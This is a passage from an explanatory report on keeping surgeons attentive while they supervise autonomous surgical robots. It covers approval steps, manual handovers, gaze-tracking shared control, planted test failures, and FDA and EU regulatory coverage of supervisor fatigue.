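Relying on the alerts could still be safer than watching without them. At the detection rates in the soft-tissue trials, a surgeon who stopped watching but responded correctly to every alert would miss about one failure in ten. A tired surgeon watching without alerts might miss more. But the failures that trigger no alert could include the most dangerous ones, and neither experiment tested whether a person would notice them.

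### Approving, correcting and taking turns

A robot can involve the surgeon by showing each planned step and waiting for approval. The kidney robot did this before every cut, though Kilmer and colleagues did not measure whether it kept the supervisor alert. But approving steps can become a habit. In 2001, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter reported that airline pilots who had to approve a cockpit system's proposals sometimes accepted ones that conflicted with their own goals.

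An approval step probably works better if the surgeon cannot answer without looking. Before showing its own plan, the robot could have the surgeon mark where the next stitch should go or point out the tube it is about to clip. This would take a few seconds per step, little compared with the 100 seconds STITCH 2.0 takes for a stitch, but it would interrupt a surgeon who was using the time to check something else.

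Spoken corrections are another way to keep the surgeon involved. SRT-H can take instructions in ordinary language, so a surgeon can redirect an arm without taking the controls. No one seems to have tested whether this helps the surgeon stay attentive, and the surgeon would make fewer corrections as the robot improved. The surgeon would also still need a stop button, because a tool moving at 2 millimetres a second, like the kidney robot's, would travel 4 millimetres during a two-second instruction.

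The best evidence for giving work back to the supervisor comes from a flight simulation that Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy published in 1996. For three half-hour sessions, people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system corrected engine faults. They also had to notice when the system failed to correct one. In the middle of the second session, some of them took over the engine task for ten minutes and then handed it back.

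During the first 40 minutes, every group missed most of the automation's failures. People who then took manual control for ten minutes caught significantly more failures afterward than they had before. The improvement was similar whether everyone in a group took over at a fixed time or only those who had been monitoring poorly did.

These participants were busy with two other tasks throughout, so they probably did not have passive fatigue. Doing the engine task may have reminded them what a fault looked like, or encouraged them to check the gauges more often. The experiment supports returning control as a way to improve monitoring, but it doesn't show that manual work restores alertness after a long period with nothing to do.

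A surgeon could sew every sixth stitch by hand. With STITCH 2.0, this would limit each stretch of watching to a little over eight minutes. It might also shorten the operation, since a surgeon sews much faster than the robot, if the two handovers took less than about a minute and a half. But a few seconds of sewing is far less than ten minutes of manual control, and each handover is another chance to drop the needle or misjudge the thread. Sewing several stitches in a row would need fewer handovers and might help attention more, but the robot would do less of the sewing.

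### Conversation and other secondary tasks

A game or a conversation gives an underloaded person something to think about. In 2014, Catherine Neubauer, Gerald Matthews and Dyani Saxby tested a trivia game and phone conversations as remedies for fatigue in a simulated automated car. Both seemed to help drivers feel more engaged. But in a 2023 experiment from the same research programme, neither a conversation nor a quiz made drivers brake sooner. Jarosch's quiz was associated with better takeovers after 50 minutes, but only compared with a very dull task.

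A quiz on a separate screen would take a supervising surgeon's eyes off the wound. Conversation leaves the eyes free but still competes for attention, as it did for the 747 pilots.

Describing the robot's actions to a trainee would require the surgeon to watch them, but constant commentary may slow the surgeon's response to problems. In 2014, Angela Young, Peter Chapman and David Crundall found that people who gave a running commentary on driving videos responded more slowly to hazards. An occasional question from the trainee, such as which way the needle will turn next, might keep the surgeon thinking ahead without the burden of constant talk. Silence is probably better near a blood vessel, where even a short delay could matter.

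### Robots that check whether the surgeon is looking

A robot can also adjust how much it does according to how closely the surgeon is watching. Chen, Zou and colleagues built such a system for drilling a screw hole in a vertebra (*Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human–Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement*, 2024). The surgeon wears an augmented-reality headset that tracks their eyes, and rests a hand on a device that controls the drill.

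The software works out what share of the last two seconds the surgeon has spent looking steadily at the vertebra, the drill or the planned path. Above 90%, the robot pushes the drill forward by itself. Below 10%, it stops pushing, and the drill advances only if the surgeon moves it. In between, its share of the control rises in proportion:

robot's share = (attention − 0.1) ÷ 0.8

When the surgeon's attention is at 50%, for example, the robot's share is one half. The robot keeps the drill on the planned line at every level of attention.

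Three people each drilled a 30-millimetre hole in artificial bone under full robot control, full manual control and the shared system. Chen and colleagues do not say that the participants were surgeons. During each attempt, they spent 20 seconds solving arithmetic problems on another screen. A fully automatic drill, set to 1 millimetre a second, could advance 20 millimetres unwatched in that time. The drill moved least during the distraction under the shared system, which also required the least physical effort over the whole task. The study had three participants and no statistical tests, so its results show only that the idea can work.

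The inattention in the experiment was also easy to detect, because the participants looked away. A surgeon with passive fatigue may keep looking at the drill while thinking about something else, and this system would treat that surgeon as fully attentive. At a console, where the surgeon's face is in a viewer, the eyes may rarely leave the image. Blinking or slow eye movements might reveal sleepiness, but Chen and colleagues did not measure them.

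Withdrawing help from an inattentive surgeon is fairly safe with a drill, which stops advancing when nobody pushes it, but riskier with a suturing robot. If the robot handed over a half-placed needle, the surgeon might let it slip. It would be better for the robot to pause with the needle secure and sound an alert. The system would also have to allow for useful glances elsewhere, since a surgeon who looks at the patient's heart rate for two seconds is still supervising.

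### Planted failures

Planted weapon images test baggage screeners and keep them from expecting every bag to be safe. Planted failures during an autonomous phase would likewise make faults seem less rare to the supervising surgeon, and the surgeon's response would show the hospital whether they were paying attention.

In a 2007 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching simulated baggage missed fewer rare targets if they had short bursts of practice in which targets were common and the computer told them whether they were right. The practice seems to have made them more willing to report a target. A growing reluctance to report is also the most likely reason a supervising surgeon would miss a failure. The method is therefore worth trying in surgery, although no one appears to have done so.

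Planting a failure in a live operation is much harder to justify than planting a picture of a weapon in a baggage scan. If a screener reports the false weapon, the computer displays a message that it was a test, and the bag moves on. A surgeon who sees a false fault may stop the robot, take the controls and pull on a sound thread. Making the robot misplace a real stitch would be worse, because the test itself would harm the patient.

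A false fault laid over the video to test a surgeon's attention could briefly hide real bleeding, even if the image was otherwise harmless. A surgeon who knew about the tests might also hesitate over a real fault, wondering whether it was another test. The software could show false faults only while the instruments were clear of the tissue, but surgeons would soon learn that faults at those moments were probably false. Patients would also have to consent to the tests.

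Practice outside the operation avoids these problems. Before an autonomous phase, the surgeon could spend a few minutes trying to spot faulty stitches in recordings that contain many, and be told immediately which ones they missed. This would take time and a good library of recordings, and it wouldn't show whether the surgeon was still attentive half an hour later.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA's web page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* states that a robotically assisted surgical device is not a robot because "it cannot perform surgery without direct human control". That describes a da Vinci well enough, but it is less accurate for a waterjet that follows an outline by itself while the surgeon watches.

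The FDA's draft guidance of September 2026 tells manufacturers what to include when they apply to sell a robotically assisted surgical device. According to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an account by the insurer Medmarc, the draft covers devices that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. It excludes autonomous robots, although the FDA says that some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. A robot that sews by itself while a surgeon watches is both supervised and autonomous, so its maker would probably have to ask the FDA which parts of the guidance apply.

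Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, lists the main subjects of the 50-page draft, including system delays, instrument control, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training. Neither Kelly nor Medmarc mentions the supervisor's attention, fatigue or takeover tests. Their summaries are short and may omit these details, but the draft probably covers supervisors only briefly, if at all, because it excludes autonomous robots.

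*Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that industry and patient groups that commented on the draft mainly asked for narrower cybersecurity requirements, consistency with other FDA guidance, and answers about animal testing and simulation. None of their main requests concerned the supervising surgeon either.

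The FDA took up autonomy separately at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to discuss their experience with these devices and how to evaluate the benefits and risks. Medmarc also lists terminology, technical questions and future policy as topics. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* notes that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems. None of the announced topics specifically covers supervisors' fatigue or takeover, though both would belong in a discussion of risks.

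In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, slides from August 2026, Heather Agler, a deputy director in the FDA office that covers surgical devices, lists preventing errors due to fatigue as a possible benefit of autonomy. The possible risks Agler lists include people deferring to a machine that is wrong, losing awareness of the patient or device because they have less to do with it, and being unable to interrupt the machine before it carries out an error. Agler suggests human factors testing, in which people try out a device under realistic conditions, as one way to reduce such risks. Agler also warns manufacturers that adding autonomy may move a device into a higher risk class, with a stricter review.

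Existing human factors tests could miss passive fatigue. The FDA's general guidance from 2016 recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. If one surgeon in ten failed to take over properly, a test with 15 surgeons would have about a one in five chance of finding no failures (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). If the simulated fault appeared in the first few minutes, the test would measure only how surgeons respond before they tire. A manufacturer could instead have each surgeon watch for the length of the longest autonomous phase the device allows, then introduce a fault that triggers no alarm.

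Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can detect malfunctions, remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, and stop it safely. The article sets no limit on how long one person may watch and doesn't prescribe a takeover test. Its requirements do not yet apply to medical devices.

Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that surgical robots are among the FDA's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October. The FDA could use that guidance to ask manufacturers how long surgeons had been watching before they were tested on taking over, and to have the label state the longest period of watching that those tests support.

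### What patients expect

Patients interviewed in 2026 expected surgeons to oversee the robot actively and were concerned about overreliance on it. Their expectation is reasonable, but people find active oversight hard to sustain. A patient told that a surgeon will supervise the robot may picture the surgeon following every stitch, even forty minutes into an uneventful closure. Before the patient consents, the surgeon could explain which parts the robot will do alone, how long they will last and what will happen if it fails.
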